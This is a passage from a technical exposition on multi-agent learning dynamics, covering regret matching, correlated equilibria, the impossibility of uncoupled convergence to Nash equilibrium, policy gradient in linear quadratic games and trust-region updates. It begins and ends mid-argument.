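where u(s, r) is again its payoff for playing s against r, and the sum runs over rounds t = 1 to T. After the 118 rounds in the table, the row player has won 46 times. Always playing row 1 would have won 49 times, row 2 would have won 19 times and row 3 would have won 50 times, so its regrets are 3, −27 and 4.

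*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching, which turns these numbers into probabilities. In the simplest version, the agent plays each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. If no regret is positive, it may choose any action. The row player above would next play row 3 with probability 4/7 and row 1 with probability 3/7, whereas a fictitious player would play row 3 for certain.

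Regret matching is a no-regret method. The proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell, and its main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has m actions. Let R⁺(k) be the regret for k if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sum of these numbers. If S is positive, the agent plays each action j with probability p(j) = R⁺(j)/S. When the others play r, the regret for k changes on average by u(k, r) − Σ p(j)u(j, r). Multiplying each change by R⁺(k) and adding them up gives

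Σ R⁺(k)u(k, r) − S · Σ p(j)u(j, r) = 0,

because S · p(j) = R⁺(j). The average change is therefore at right angles to the current list of positive regrets, and does not lengthen that list to first order. The sum of the squares of the positive regrets grows by at most m per round on average, so after T rounds its expected value is at most mT. The expected largest positive regret is then at most √(mT), or √(m/T) per round. With three actions and 30,000 rounds, that is 0.01 per round.

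This calculation makes no assumption about how the others learn or what they want. They may even know the agent's method, as long as they can't see its random draw before choosing their own moves.

### How the guarantees combine

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Imagine a referee who draws a joint choice from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain, on average, by disobeying any instruction while the others obey. If z(s, r) is the probability that a given player is told s and the others are told r, this means that for every pair of actions j and k

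Σ z(j, r)[u(k, r) − u(j, r)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others may be told.

A coarse correlated equilibrium has to pass a weaker test. Each player decides before hearing its instruction whether to obey or to commit to a fixed action k. As Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, define it, no player may gain by committing:

Σ z(s, r)[u(k, r) − u(s, r)] ≤ 0 for every k,

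where the sum now runs over all joint choices. Adding the first set of inequalities over all instructions j gives the second, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent.

No referee is needed for learning agents to approach these sets. Let z(s, r) be the share of the first T rounds in which the joint choice (s, r) occurred. Then:

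1. An agent's regret for k, divided by T, equals Σ z(s, r)[u(k, r) − u(s, r)], because grouping the rounds by joint choice doesn't change the sum.
2. If every agent uses a no-regret method, no such sum stays above zero for any agent or any k. Each agent's guarantee is unconditional, so all of them hold at once, even while everyone is learning.
3. Suppose the joint frequencies kept returning to points at least some fixed distance from the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Infinitely many of these points would cluster around some limit. By step 2 this limit satisfies every inequality, so it belongs to the set, which is a contradiction.

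The joint frequencies therefore approach the set. Agents need to eliminate a finer kind of regret, often called internal regret, to approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria. For actions j and k, this is the gain the agent would have made by switching to k in every round where it played j. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all average internal regrets fall to zero or below.

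In Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, an agent repeats its last action j with some probability and switches to another action k with a probability proportional to its positive internal regret for playing j instead of k. The group converges to the set if every agent uses this procedure. But they point out that an adversary who knows the procedure can keep the agent's regrets positive, so the guarantee depends on how the others behave. They also give a version whose guarantee holds however the others behave, but it requires the agent to solve a system of equations in every round.

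The main procedure also needs inertia, which is a chance that an agent keeps its current action even when it sees a better one. Without inertia, two agents who want to match could keep switching at the same time and alternate forever between the two mismatched pairs of actions. Tossing a coin before each change broke a similar cycle in the case where two agents shared a payoff and each chose 0 or 1.

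In Shapley's game, one correlated equilibrium gives probability 1/6 to each of the six joint choices in the cycle. A row player told to play row 1 knows that the column player was told 1 or 3, with equal probability. Row 1 and row 3 each win with probability 1/2 and row 2 never wins, so the row player can't gain by disobeying. The same reasoning applies to every other instruction and to the column player. Each player's average payoff is 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium. In both equilibria, each player plays every action 1/3 of the time. The payoffs differ because the correlated choices avoid the three cells where both players get 0.

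### What small regrets allow

In Shapley's game, the joint frequencies of fictitious play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria but keep moving around it forever, never converging to a single point. They approach the set because both players' regret per round goes to zero. The row player's largest regret is 4 after 118 rounds and grows by only one every two runs, while the runs lengthen exponentially. The column player's regret grows equally slowly.

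They don't approach the set of correlated equilibria. In the first 118 rounds, the row player chose row 1 in 76 rounds and won 30 of them. If it had played row 3 in those rounds, it would have won 46. Internal regrets of this kind return in every cycle, because the player keeps playing each action for longer after it stops winning than while it was winning.

Ostrovski and van Strien proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every two-player game. When it fails to reach a Nash equilibrium, it often gives the players higher payoffs than that equilibrium would. In Shapley's game, a player with no regret must win at least as often as the opponent plays their most frequent action, which is at least a third of the time because there are only three actions. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore gives each player an average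 payoff of at least 1/3. The Nash equilibrium gives exactly 1/3, so it is the worst point in the set for both players. Under fictitious play, the long-run average payoffs swing between about 0.41 and 0.59.

Regret-matching agents don't settle in Shapley's game either. Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues, in *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium*, simulated two players using the simplest form of regret matching. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the swings in the frequencies shrank from 0.02 after 1,000 rounds to 0.0075 after 10,000. In Shapley's game, both the probabilities and the frequencies went through ever longer cycles whose swings did not shrink, and the internal regrets did not vanish.

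They also tested Hedge, a no-regret method that weights each action exponentially by the total payoff it would have earned. When they restarted it at growing intervals in a simulation, with a smaller step size each time, the internal regrets in Shapley's game appeared to converge to zero and the frequencies to the Nash equilibrium, though this does not prove convergence. A plausible reason for the result is that each restart discards the long record that lengthens the runs.

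Banerjee and Peng, in *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, designed a no-regret learner whose play does converge in Shapley's game when both players use it. So no-regret learners can converge in this game, but the designer must tell each of these agents its part of an equilibrium in advance, because the agent adjusts an action's probability faster when it is below its equilibrium value and more slowly when it is above.

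Shapley's game also makes small regrets look better than they are, because every point in the set is at least as good as the Nash equilibrium. Jafari and colleagues used another game, in which two players each earn 3, 2 or 1 for matching on the first, second or third action, and nothing otherwise. Matching on the third action is a Nash equilibrium and leaves neither player with any regret, although both could earn three times as much. The players earn even less, only 6/11 each, in the equilibrium where they independently choose the three actions with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. In the simulations, play usually settled on the best outcome but sometimes on the second best.

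Some games have better bounds. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (2017) notes that, under a condition on the payoffs, total welfare at every coarse correlated equilibrium is close to the best possible. In zero-sum games, the players' overall action frequencies at a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium when treated as independent mixed strategies. No-regret learners in those games therefore find equilibrium strategies by averaging their play, even if neither ever plays its average strategy.

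### Whether play itself converges

A system that acts on its current strategy benefits little from a good average. Researchers therefore also study last-iterate convergence, in which the agents' current strategies approach an equilibrium. Most of the positive results are for zero-sum games, and even there convergence depends on the method. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that a widely used variant of regret matching, which resets negative regrets to zero, can fail to converge in a three-by-three zero-sum game.

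Li and Huang prove that, with another variant, play converges to a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game given by a payoff matrix. In each round, both agents first compute tentative strategies from predicted payoffs, then update using the payoffs at those strategies. The larger an agent's regrets are overall, the smaller its step. Li and Huang show that the overall size of the regrets never falls and has a finite limit, so the step size settles too. The strategies could still drift among several equilibria, but a separate argument using a potential function rules that out.

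Near a unique equilibrium, the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round if the final step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. Li and Huang ran the method on 216 random games, and the step size met this condition in all 184 where they could determine the limit numerically. But the theorem applies only when both agents run this algorithm against each other.

Even when play converges, there may be no useful limit on how long it takes. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) discusses a version of Hedge that anticipates the next payoff. Its play converges in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, but no single rate of convergence holds for all of them. Outside zero-sum games, *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025)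 studies convergence in symmetric games with two actions per player, and cites work that found chaotic behaviour in broad classes of other games. A general theorem shows that no learning rule in a large family converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

Recent work confirms that the cycle in Shapley's game is hard to escape. A cycle is stable if play that starts near it keeps following it. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a cycle is stable under continuous-time fictitious play exactly when it is stable under continuous-time Hedge. They also give an efficient test for whether a given cycle is stable.

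The players' rankings of outcomes can be enough to show that a cycle is stable. In a graph of the joint choices, an arrow leads from one to another whenever one player can make that change alone without lowering its own payoff. A cycle of arrows is stable if no arrow leads out of it. Shapley's six-step cycle meets this condition in his general version of the game, where the three outcomes outside the cycle are strictly the worst for both players.

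## Gradient learners with different goals

Fictitious play and regret matching keep counts for a handful of actions. An agent with many continuous parameters, such as a neural network, usually learns by gradient steps instead. Each step changes its parameters slightly in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. For one agent with a smooth payoff in fixed surroundings, small enough steps never lower the payoff. When several agents have different payoffs, there may be no potential function. Whether they settle then depends on how each agent's gradient responds to changes in the others' parameters.

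### Stability near an equilibrium

Consider again the pair in which one agent wants its number x to equal a·y and the other wants its number y to equal b·x. Suppose their payoffs are −(x − ay)²/2 and −(y − bx)²/2. If both follow their gradients in very small steps, their numbers change at the rates

dx/dt = −x + ay and dy/dt = bx − y.

The four coefficients form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of agent j's number on agent i's motion. Each eigenvalue of this matrix describes how some combination of deviations from the rest point changes over time. The deviations shrink if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grow if it is positive, and an imaginary part makes them rotate. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the agents return to the rest point after any small disturbance. If one has a positive real part, almost no nearby starting points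 lead to the rest point.

The eigenvalues here are −1 ± √(ab). Each agent alone approaches its target at rate 1, but together they settle only if ab < 1. With a = b = 1.2, one eigenvalue is 0.2, so deviations grow. If ab is negative, the square root is imaginary and the pair spirals in, however strong the responses are. The eigenvalues therefore depend on the direction of each response, which the small-gain condition does not include.

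For curved payoffs, the same test applies to the matrix of slopes at the rest point. You often don't need to compute the eigenvalues, because their sum equals the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the trace is zero, the eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts.

### No uncoupled rule works in every game

Following the gradient is only one way to learn, and a better rule might settle where it fails. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a large class of rules can't always succeed. They call a rule uncoupled if no player's motion depends on the other players' payoffs:

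dx(i)/dt = F(i)(x; u(i)),

where x lists everyone's current strategies and u(i) is player i's own payoff function. Players may see what the others do, but not what the others want. The theorem is that no uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game considered has exactly one.

The theorem does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs. Without the restriction on information, convergence would be easy, because every player could move straight towards its part of the equilibrium. To do that, a player must know where the equilibrium is, which depends on everyone's payoffs.

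One of the two proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each choose a first or a second action. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If player i succeeds, it gets 1 for the second action and a(i), a number close to 1, for the first. Otherwise it gets 0.

Let x(i) be the probability that player i chooses the first action. Player 1's first action earns a(1)·(1 − x(2)) on average and its second earns x(2), so player 1 is indifferent when x(2) = a(1)/(1 + a(1)). In the only equilibrium, all three players are indifferent. The equilibrium value of x(2) therefore depends only on a(1), that of x(3) only on a(2), and that of x(1) only on a(3). If every a(i) is 1, all three probabilities are 1/2.

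Suppose an uncoupled rule reached equilibrium in all of these games. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Keep a(1) = 1, and let f(x(1), x(2), x(3)) be player 1's motion under the rule.
2. Choose a(3) so that the equilibrium is (y, 1/2, 1/2), for some y near 1/2. Players must stay at an equilibrium once they are there, so f(y, 1/2, 1/2) = 0.
3. Player 1's payoff is the same for every choice of a(3), so f is the same function in all these games. In the original game, too, f is therefore zero at (y, 1/2, 1/2) for every y near 1/2. Player 1's motion does not respond to its own deviation, and the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero.
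4. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The trace is zero, so the equilibrium does not pass the stability test.

A player could damp the motion by pulling its own probability back towards 1/2. But a similar game has its equilibrium elsewhere, and there the pull would lead the player to the wrong probability. The player can't tell the two games apart because they differ only in another player's payoff.

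Changing a(2) and a(3) together shows that player 1's motion doesn't respond to x(3) either, so it can respond only to x(2), at some rate c. Likewise, player 2 can respond only to x(3), at a rate d, and player 3 only to x(1), at a rate e. Every eigenvalue λ then satisfies λ³ = cde. The three cube roots of a nonzero number are spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part, whatever the signs of c, d and e. For gradient learners all three rates are −2, and the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. If all three players deviate equally, they return to equilibrium. Any other deviation spirals outwards, growing by about 11% per step when the step size is 0.1.

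The other proof needs only two players. Each chooses a point in a disk and, near the centre, wants to match twice the other's choice. The idea is easiest to see with one number each. Player 1 must stop whenever x = 2y, because player 2 might want exactly y whatever player 1 does, in which case (2y, y) is the equilibrium. Near zero, player 1's motion is therefore −p(x − 2y), and player 2's is −q(y − 2x). Both p and q are positive because each player must approach its best response when the other stays put. The product of the two eigenvalues is pq − 4pq = −3pq. Since it is negative, one eigenvalue is positive, and no choice of speeds p and q can change that. (Hart and Mas-Colell need a disk because a continuous game of this kind on an interval would have other equilibria.)

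The theorem assumes that the rule is deterministic and smooth, runs in continuous time, and depends only on current strategies, not earlier ones. "Reaching equilibrium" means arriving from every starting point and passing the eigenvalue test at the equilibrium, which excludes some slower kinds of convergence. The rule must also work in every game close to the given one. The theorem holds however narrowly "close" is defined, so the failure doesn't depend on a numerical coincidence.

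Uncoupled rules do converge in some special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family gives a player information about the others. For example, a player who knows that the game is zero-sum can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own. Uncoupled rules such as regret matching can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

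### Random search with a short memory

Three years later the same two economists dropped the requirements that rules be deterministic and have no memory. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players act in rounds, see everyone's actions and know only their own payoffs. If the game has a pure equilibrium, in which each player uses a single action for certain, play reaches one with probability 1 when every player follows this rule:

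- If all players repeated their actions over the last two rounds, and your own action is a best response, play it again.
- Otherwise, choose an action at random.

If the last two rounds differed, everyone chooses at random. They may choose the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, after which every player passes the test and stays. If they repeat a joint choice that is not an equilibrium, at least one player fails the test and may break the repetition. The players therefore have some chance of reaching a repeated equilibrium within three rounds from any state, and since there are finitely many states, they eventually reach one. Players test when a joint choice repeats, so none of them has to know whether the others are satisfied.

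Remembering only one round is not enough. Hart and Mas-Colell give this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is row 3 and column 3. In every cell, at least one player is already playing a best response. A one-round rule must keep that player in place, because the other player's payoffs might make the current cell the game's only equilibrium. At most one player therefore moves at a time. If the row player is at row 3, every column is a best response for the column player, who stays. Likewise, if the column player is at column 3, the row player stays. So play never reaches the equilibrium unless it starts there.

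The successful rule amounts to exhaustive search and can be very slow. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the chance of hitting it in two consecutive random rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For games with only mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell prove a weaker result, that the frequencies of play converge to an approximate equilibrium if players have a longer but finite memory of past rounds. For the round-by-round probabilities to converge too, players need a more flexible memory than a record of the most recent rounds.

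Simple rules may also do much better in typical games than in the worst ones. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) prove that in all but a small fraction of games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties, a path of best responses leads from every joint choice that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. That fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of players, provided that there are few actions relative to players. In the games that have these paths, players can reach a pure equilibrium with only one round of memory and a version of the coin-tossing rule that stopped the two agents with one payoff from cycling.

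Johnston and colleagues treat every ranking of outcomes as equally likely in their count, and the games that designed agents play may be far from typical under that assumption. They also don't address how long convergence takes. They show that games with a potential function are extremely rare among games with many players, so their result doesn't depend on such a function existing.

### Rules that can use everyone's payoffs

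The 2003 theorem does not apply to an agent that knows all the payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that even this knowledge doesn't always help agents converge, in a certain sense of convergence. Their result covers any rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, whether or not it is uncoupled.

Their game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs. If some rule brought every starting point to the loop, it would press the whole space into a thin ring around the loop. The space contains a surface whose edge is the loop, like a soap film on a wire. The rule would have to push this surface into the ring without tearing it, while its edge stayed on the loop. That is impossible because the surface would have to cross the hole in the middle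 of the ring. So some starting points never reach the equilibria. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology that compares the shape of an attracting set with that of the space around it.

The result depends on degenerate games, which are rare. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k pure best responses, which happens only through a numerical coincidence. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges to equilibrium. It moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the sum of what each could gain by changing strategy alone. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, so players who start at one of the others stay there.

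Degeneracy matters less for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy unilaterally. If every payoff in the degenerate game changes slightly, the approximate equilibria still form a ring, and the argument still applies. The failure therefore extends to a non-negligible set of games, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But convergence here is a strict requirement that the approximate equilibria be exactly the points to which the process can return after tiny disturbances.

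Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that if convergence only means that every path ends at some Nash equilibrium, then moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium succeeds in every game, degenerate or not. The impossibility theorem excludes this rule because the theorem requires a measure of progress that treats all connected equilibria alike, and the rule favours a single point on the loop.

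They argue that the real obstacle is computing the next step. Take the straight-line rule. Anyone who can compute one step knows the direction of movement, and the chosen equilibrium lies somewhere along that line. Biggar and colleagues give an efficient method for finding all the equilibria on a given line. An efficient way to compute a step would therefore yield an efficient way to find equilibria, which most computer scientists believe doesn't exist. (In technical terms, it would imply that P = PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems that can be reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium.)

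They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always converges to Nash equilibrium. The conjecture doesn't follow directly from the difficulty of finding equilibria, because a rule might take exponentially many steps that are each easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues prove a weaker statement about rules that come with a Lyapunov function, a function of the joint state that falls with every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the steps and this function were efficient to compute in every game, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, and most researchers believe that this is false too. So a group of agents probably can't have both an update rule and a measure of their joint progress towards equilibrium that are efficient to compute for all goals the agents might have.

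The conjecture may be hard to settle. Biggar and colleagues show that, unless P = PPAD, no proof can rely only on querying the rule at a modest number of points, because a convergent rule's values at those points could reveal nothing about where the equilibria are.

### Policy gradient with one controller and with two

These theorems concern rules that must work in every game, but the difficult games might be rare in practice. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering, gives some evidence on whether they are. A controller observes a state z, which may be a list of several numbers, and chooses an action u. The next state is Az + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices, and each step adds a cost that is quadratic in z and u. The best policy has the form u = −Kz, so the controller only has to learn the matrix K. Policy gradient learns K by repeatedly moving it a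 little in the direction that lowers the total cost.

With a single number as the state, A = B = 1 and a cost of z² + u² per step, the policy u = −kz multiplies the state by 1 − k each time. Starting from z = 1, the total cost is

(1 + k²)/(2k − k²),

which is finite for k between 0 and 2 and grows without bound towards either end. It has a single flat point, at k ≈ 0.618, where the cost is about 1.618. A controller that starts anywhere between 0 and 2 and takes small enough downhill steps will reach it.

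With more numbers in the state, the picture is less simple. The average of two policies with finite costs can have an infinite cost, so the cost is not a convex function of K. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, nevertheless proved that policy gradient reaches the optimum. Their main tool is the inequality

C(K) − C(K\*) ≤ m·‖∇C(K)‖²,

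where C is the cost, K\* the best policy, ∇C(K) the slope of the cost at K, and m a constant that depends on the problem. Wherever the slope is zero, the cost is therefore already optimal, and the controller can't get stuck at a bad policy. The proof requires a first policy that already keeps the state from growing, and starting states that vary in every direction.

In a linear quadratic game, several controllers act on the same state, each with its own matrix K and its own costs. The guarantee of Fazel and colleagues holds for any one controller while the others stay fixed. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, used this to show that every point where all the slopes are zero is a Nash equilibrium, provided that the state doesn't grow there. But the controllers may never converge to such a point.

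Mazumdar and colleagues looked for such failures in randomly generated games. Each game had two players and a state of two numbers. Each player had one action, and so two parameters to learn. They kept the first player's costs and influence on the state fixed, and described the second player by three numbers: b, its influence on the first part of the state; q, the weight it placed on the second part; and r, the cost of its action. For each setting they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game by another method, and calculated the eigenvalues there.

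Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium where deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient learners who start at a random point near such an equilibrium reach it with probability zero. The share of these games was highest near r = 0.35, with b = 0 and q = 0.01, at about 250 of 1,000. With b = 0, it was at least 5% for every q and r they tried.

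They also report no failures when they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. Both searches pass close to the same setting, so this is hard to reconcile with the 5% figure, and one of the ranges may be a misprint. The percentages also depend on how they drew the games, and some games may have other equilibria that the learners could reach. Still, the experiment shows that failures are easy to find, even with only four parameters in all.

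Mazumdar and colleagues then ran policy gradient on two of the failing games, starting both players within a distance of 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a step size of 0.05. In each game, the players moved away from the equilibrium and ended up in a cycle, which was the same for different starting points. In the first game the eigenvalues, with signs as in the examples above, are −10.88, −2.02, 0.21 and 0.06. Deviations in the fastest-growing direction therefore increase by about 1% per step near the equilibrium. In the second game the growing pair is 0.01 ± 0.08i, so deviations take on the order of a thousand steps to double, and the players could seem to have settled over a short run.

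Smaller steps would not remove these cycles, because the eigenvalues describe the motion in the limit of very small steps. Averaging works for no-regret learners in zero-sum games, but it doesn't help here because the average parameters did not match the equilibrium. The experiments used exact gradients, but Mazumdar and colleagues argue that learners who estimate gradients from samples have the same problem, because they follow the same motion on average.

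If the two controllers' costs are exactly opposed, this kind of failure can't occur. The players' effects on each other's slopes then have opposite signs, as in the pair with a = 1 and b = −1, so they can't make deviations grow. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gives three gradient methods that converge to the equilibrium even when they start far from it. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) shows convergence under weaker assumptions by having one player lead and the other respond. Either player can lead, but they have to agree on who does, and the initial pair of policies has to be suitable.

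### Learners that anticipate each other

Several modified gradient methods are designed to stop agents from circling, and they differ in what each agent has to know about the others. They can be compared on a zero-sum game in which the first agent chooses a number x and earns xy, and the second chooses y and earns −xy. In continuous time, plain gradient learners circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% with each step.

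| Method | Motion of x | Motion of y | What the first agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | y | −x | The slope of its own payoff |
| Anticipating its own payoff | (y − τx)/(1 + τ²) | (−x − τy)/(1 + τ²) | The slope of its own payoff and its recent trend |
| Adjusted gradient | y − wx | −x − wy | The slope of the other's payoff, and how x affects it |
| Opponent-aware gradient | y − 2hx | −x − 2hy | The other's payoff and update rule |

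Each of the last three methods adds a pull towards zero, so the circle becomes an inward spiral.

An agent that anticipates its own payoff replaces the current slope with a forecast of the slope a time τ ahead, based on how the slope has been changing. The learning rule is still uncoupled. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) note in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that in discrete steps it resembles "optimistic" gradient methods, which add the latest change in the slope to the slope itself. In the example, optimistic agents with steps of 0.1 move about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium with each step, instead of 0.5% further away.

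The 2003 theorem does not apply to agents that anticipate, because they have memory. The variables that record past slopes add rows with negative diagonal entries to the Jacobian, so the trace no longer has to be zero. If each player in Jordan's game could measure the trend of its payoffs exactly, forecasting with τ = 1/2 would change the eigenvalues from 1 ± 1.73i to −1 ± 1.73i, and the players would spiral in to equilibrium.

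But no fixed forecast works for all games. If all the payoffs in Jordan's game are less than half as large, players who use τ = 1/2 spiral outwards again. Toonsi and Shamma prove two results for a broad class of gradient learners with memory. For every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some rule in the class converges to it from nearby, and the same rule works for slightly different payoffs. But every rule in the class fails in some rescaled version of Jordan's game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) extends the convergence result to other families of learning rules, including ones from evolutionary game theory. Someone who knows the game can therefore choose an uncoupled rule that converges, but choosing it requires information about the other players that the agents themselves lack.

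Some equilibria are not worth stabilising. When two players choose between two options and want to match, one equilibrium is for both to randomise, but they usually do better by moving to either matched outcome. Toonsi and Shamma prove that a learner of this kind can hold the players at the randomised equilibrium only if its internal memory is unstable. They consider such a learner unsuitable, perhaps even irrational, as a model of learning.

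The adjusted gradient, often called symplectic gradient adjustment, is coupled. It isolates the part of the Jacobian that makes agents rotate and adds a correction, with weight w, that opposes the rotation. In Jordan's game, the real part of the growing pair of eigenvalues becomes 1 − 3w, so the players settle if w is above 1/3. Smaller payoffs require a larger w, but agents that know all the payoffs can adjust it. The correction doesn't help the pair of agents with a = b = 1.2, because they diverge without rotating.

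An opponent-aware learner also accounts for its influence on the other agent's learning. In the example, the first agent expects the second to move from y to y − hx, where h is the second agent's step size. It then chooses x to raise x(y − hx) instead of xy, which produces the pull of 2hx. To do this, it needs the other agent's payoff function, or a good estimate of it, and the other agent's update rule. If the other agent modifies that rule, the forecast will be wrong. It is already wrong when both agents use this method, because each expects the other to follow a plain gradient.

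## Policy improvement by agents that share one reward

If all agents receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential function, so agents that follow its gradient upward in very small steps can't cycle the way gradient learners with different goals can. Larger steps can still lower the payoff, as when two agents both switch from 0 to 1 because each expects the other to stay at 0. For a single agent, trust-region methods limit the size of each step and guarantee that the payoff never falls. Several agents can keep this guarantee if they update one at a time and each takes the earlier updates into account.

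### A safe step for one agent

Let J be the total reward an agent expects, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The advantage of an action is how much more total reward the agent expects from taking that action now and then following the current policy than from following the current policy throughout. The advantage averages to zero over the current policy's choices.

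Before adopting a new policy, the agent can estimate the gain from old data. It adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. This estimate, G, is not exact because the new policy will visit different states. But Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + G − 4Bγα²/(1−γ)².

Here B is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and α is the largest change in the policy at any state. The change at a state is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, so moving a probability of 0.1 from one action to another is a change of 0.1.

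The penalty contains α² because the estimate for step t is wrong only if the new policy departs from the old one twice. It must have chosen differently at an earlier step, which has probability at most tα, because otherwise both policies would be in the same state. It must also choose differently at step t, because otherwise its average advantage is zero. This second condition limits the average advantage to 2Bα in size, and the error to twice that, 4Bα. Multiplying tα by 4Bα gives 4Btα², and summing this over all steps with weights γ^t gives the penalty, because Σ tγ^t = γ/(1−γ)².

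An agent that chooses the policy with the highest value of G minus the penalty can't do worse than before. Keeping the old policy gives a value of zero, so the highest value is at least zero, and J rises by at least that value. This is an acceptance gate that accepts a change only if the estimated gain is at least as large as the largest possible error.

It allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, the penalty is 39,600α², while G can't exceed 200α, so the agent can justify only changes with α below about 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability. Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence is another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is never smaller than the square of the one above. J may fall under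 this limit, but *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bound the worst possible loss by an amount that depends on δ.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that needs less computation, stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once it exceeds a set factor. *Mirror Learning* (2022) points out that this doesn't really limit the size of an update, although PPO trains stably on many tasks. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies Schulman and colleagues' bound to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns reward for answers that a program can check. It measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, for which the same guarantee holds.

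The guarantee covers a single policy. Its proof assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions as it did when the agent collected its data. If the environment includes other agents, the guarantee holds only if they keep their policies fixed.

### When everyone moves at once

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the bound for agents that take trust-region steps simultaneously. Suppose one agent changes its policy by α₁ and the others change theirs by α₂. The new course of events departs from the old one as soon as any agent chooses differently, so α in the penalty becomes α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs.

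If two agents each change by a small amount α, the penalty is about four times as large as for one agent. For ten agents that each change by 0.01, it is about 91 times as large, so agents in bigger groups need to take smaller steps.

Smaller steps would keep the penalty small. G is the more serious problem. In this bound, G is the estimated gain when all the new policies act together, but an agent that treats the others as fixed calculates only the gain from its own change.

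The 0/1 example isolates this problem. The payoff was 1 if both agents choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and 0 if both do. If they choose 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

J = 1 + p + q − 3pq.

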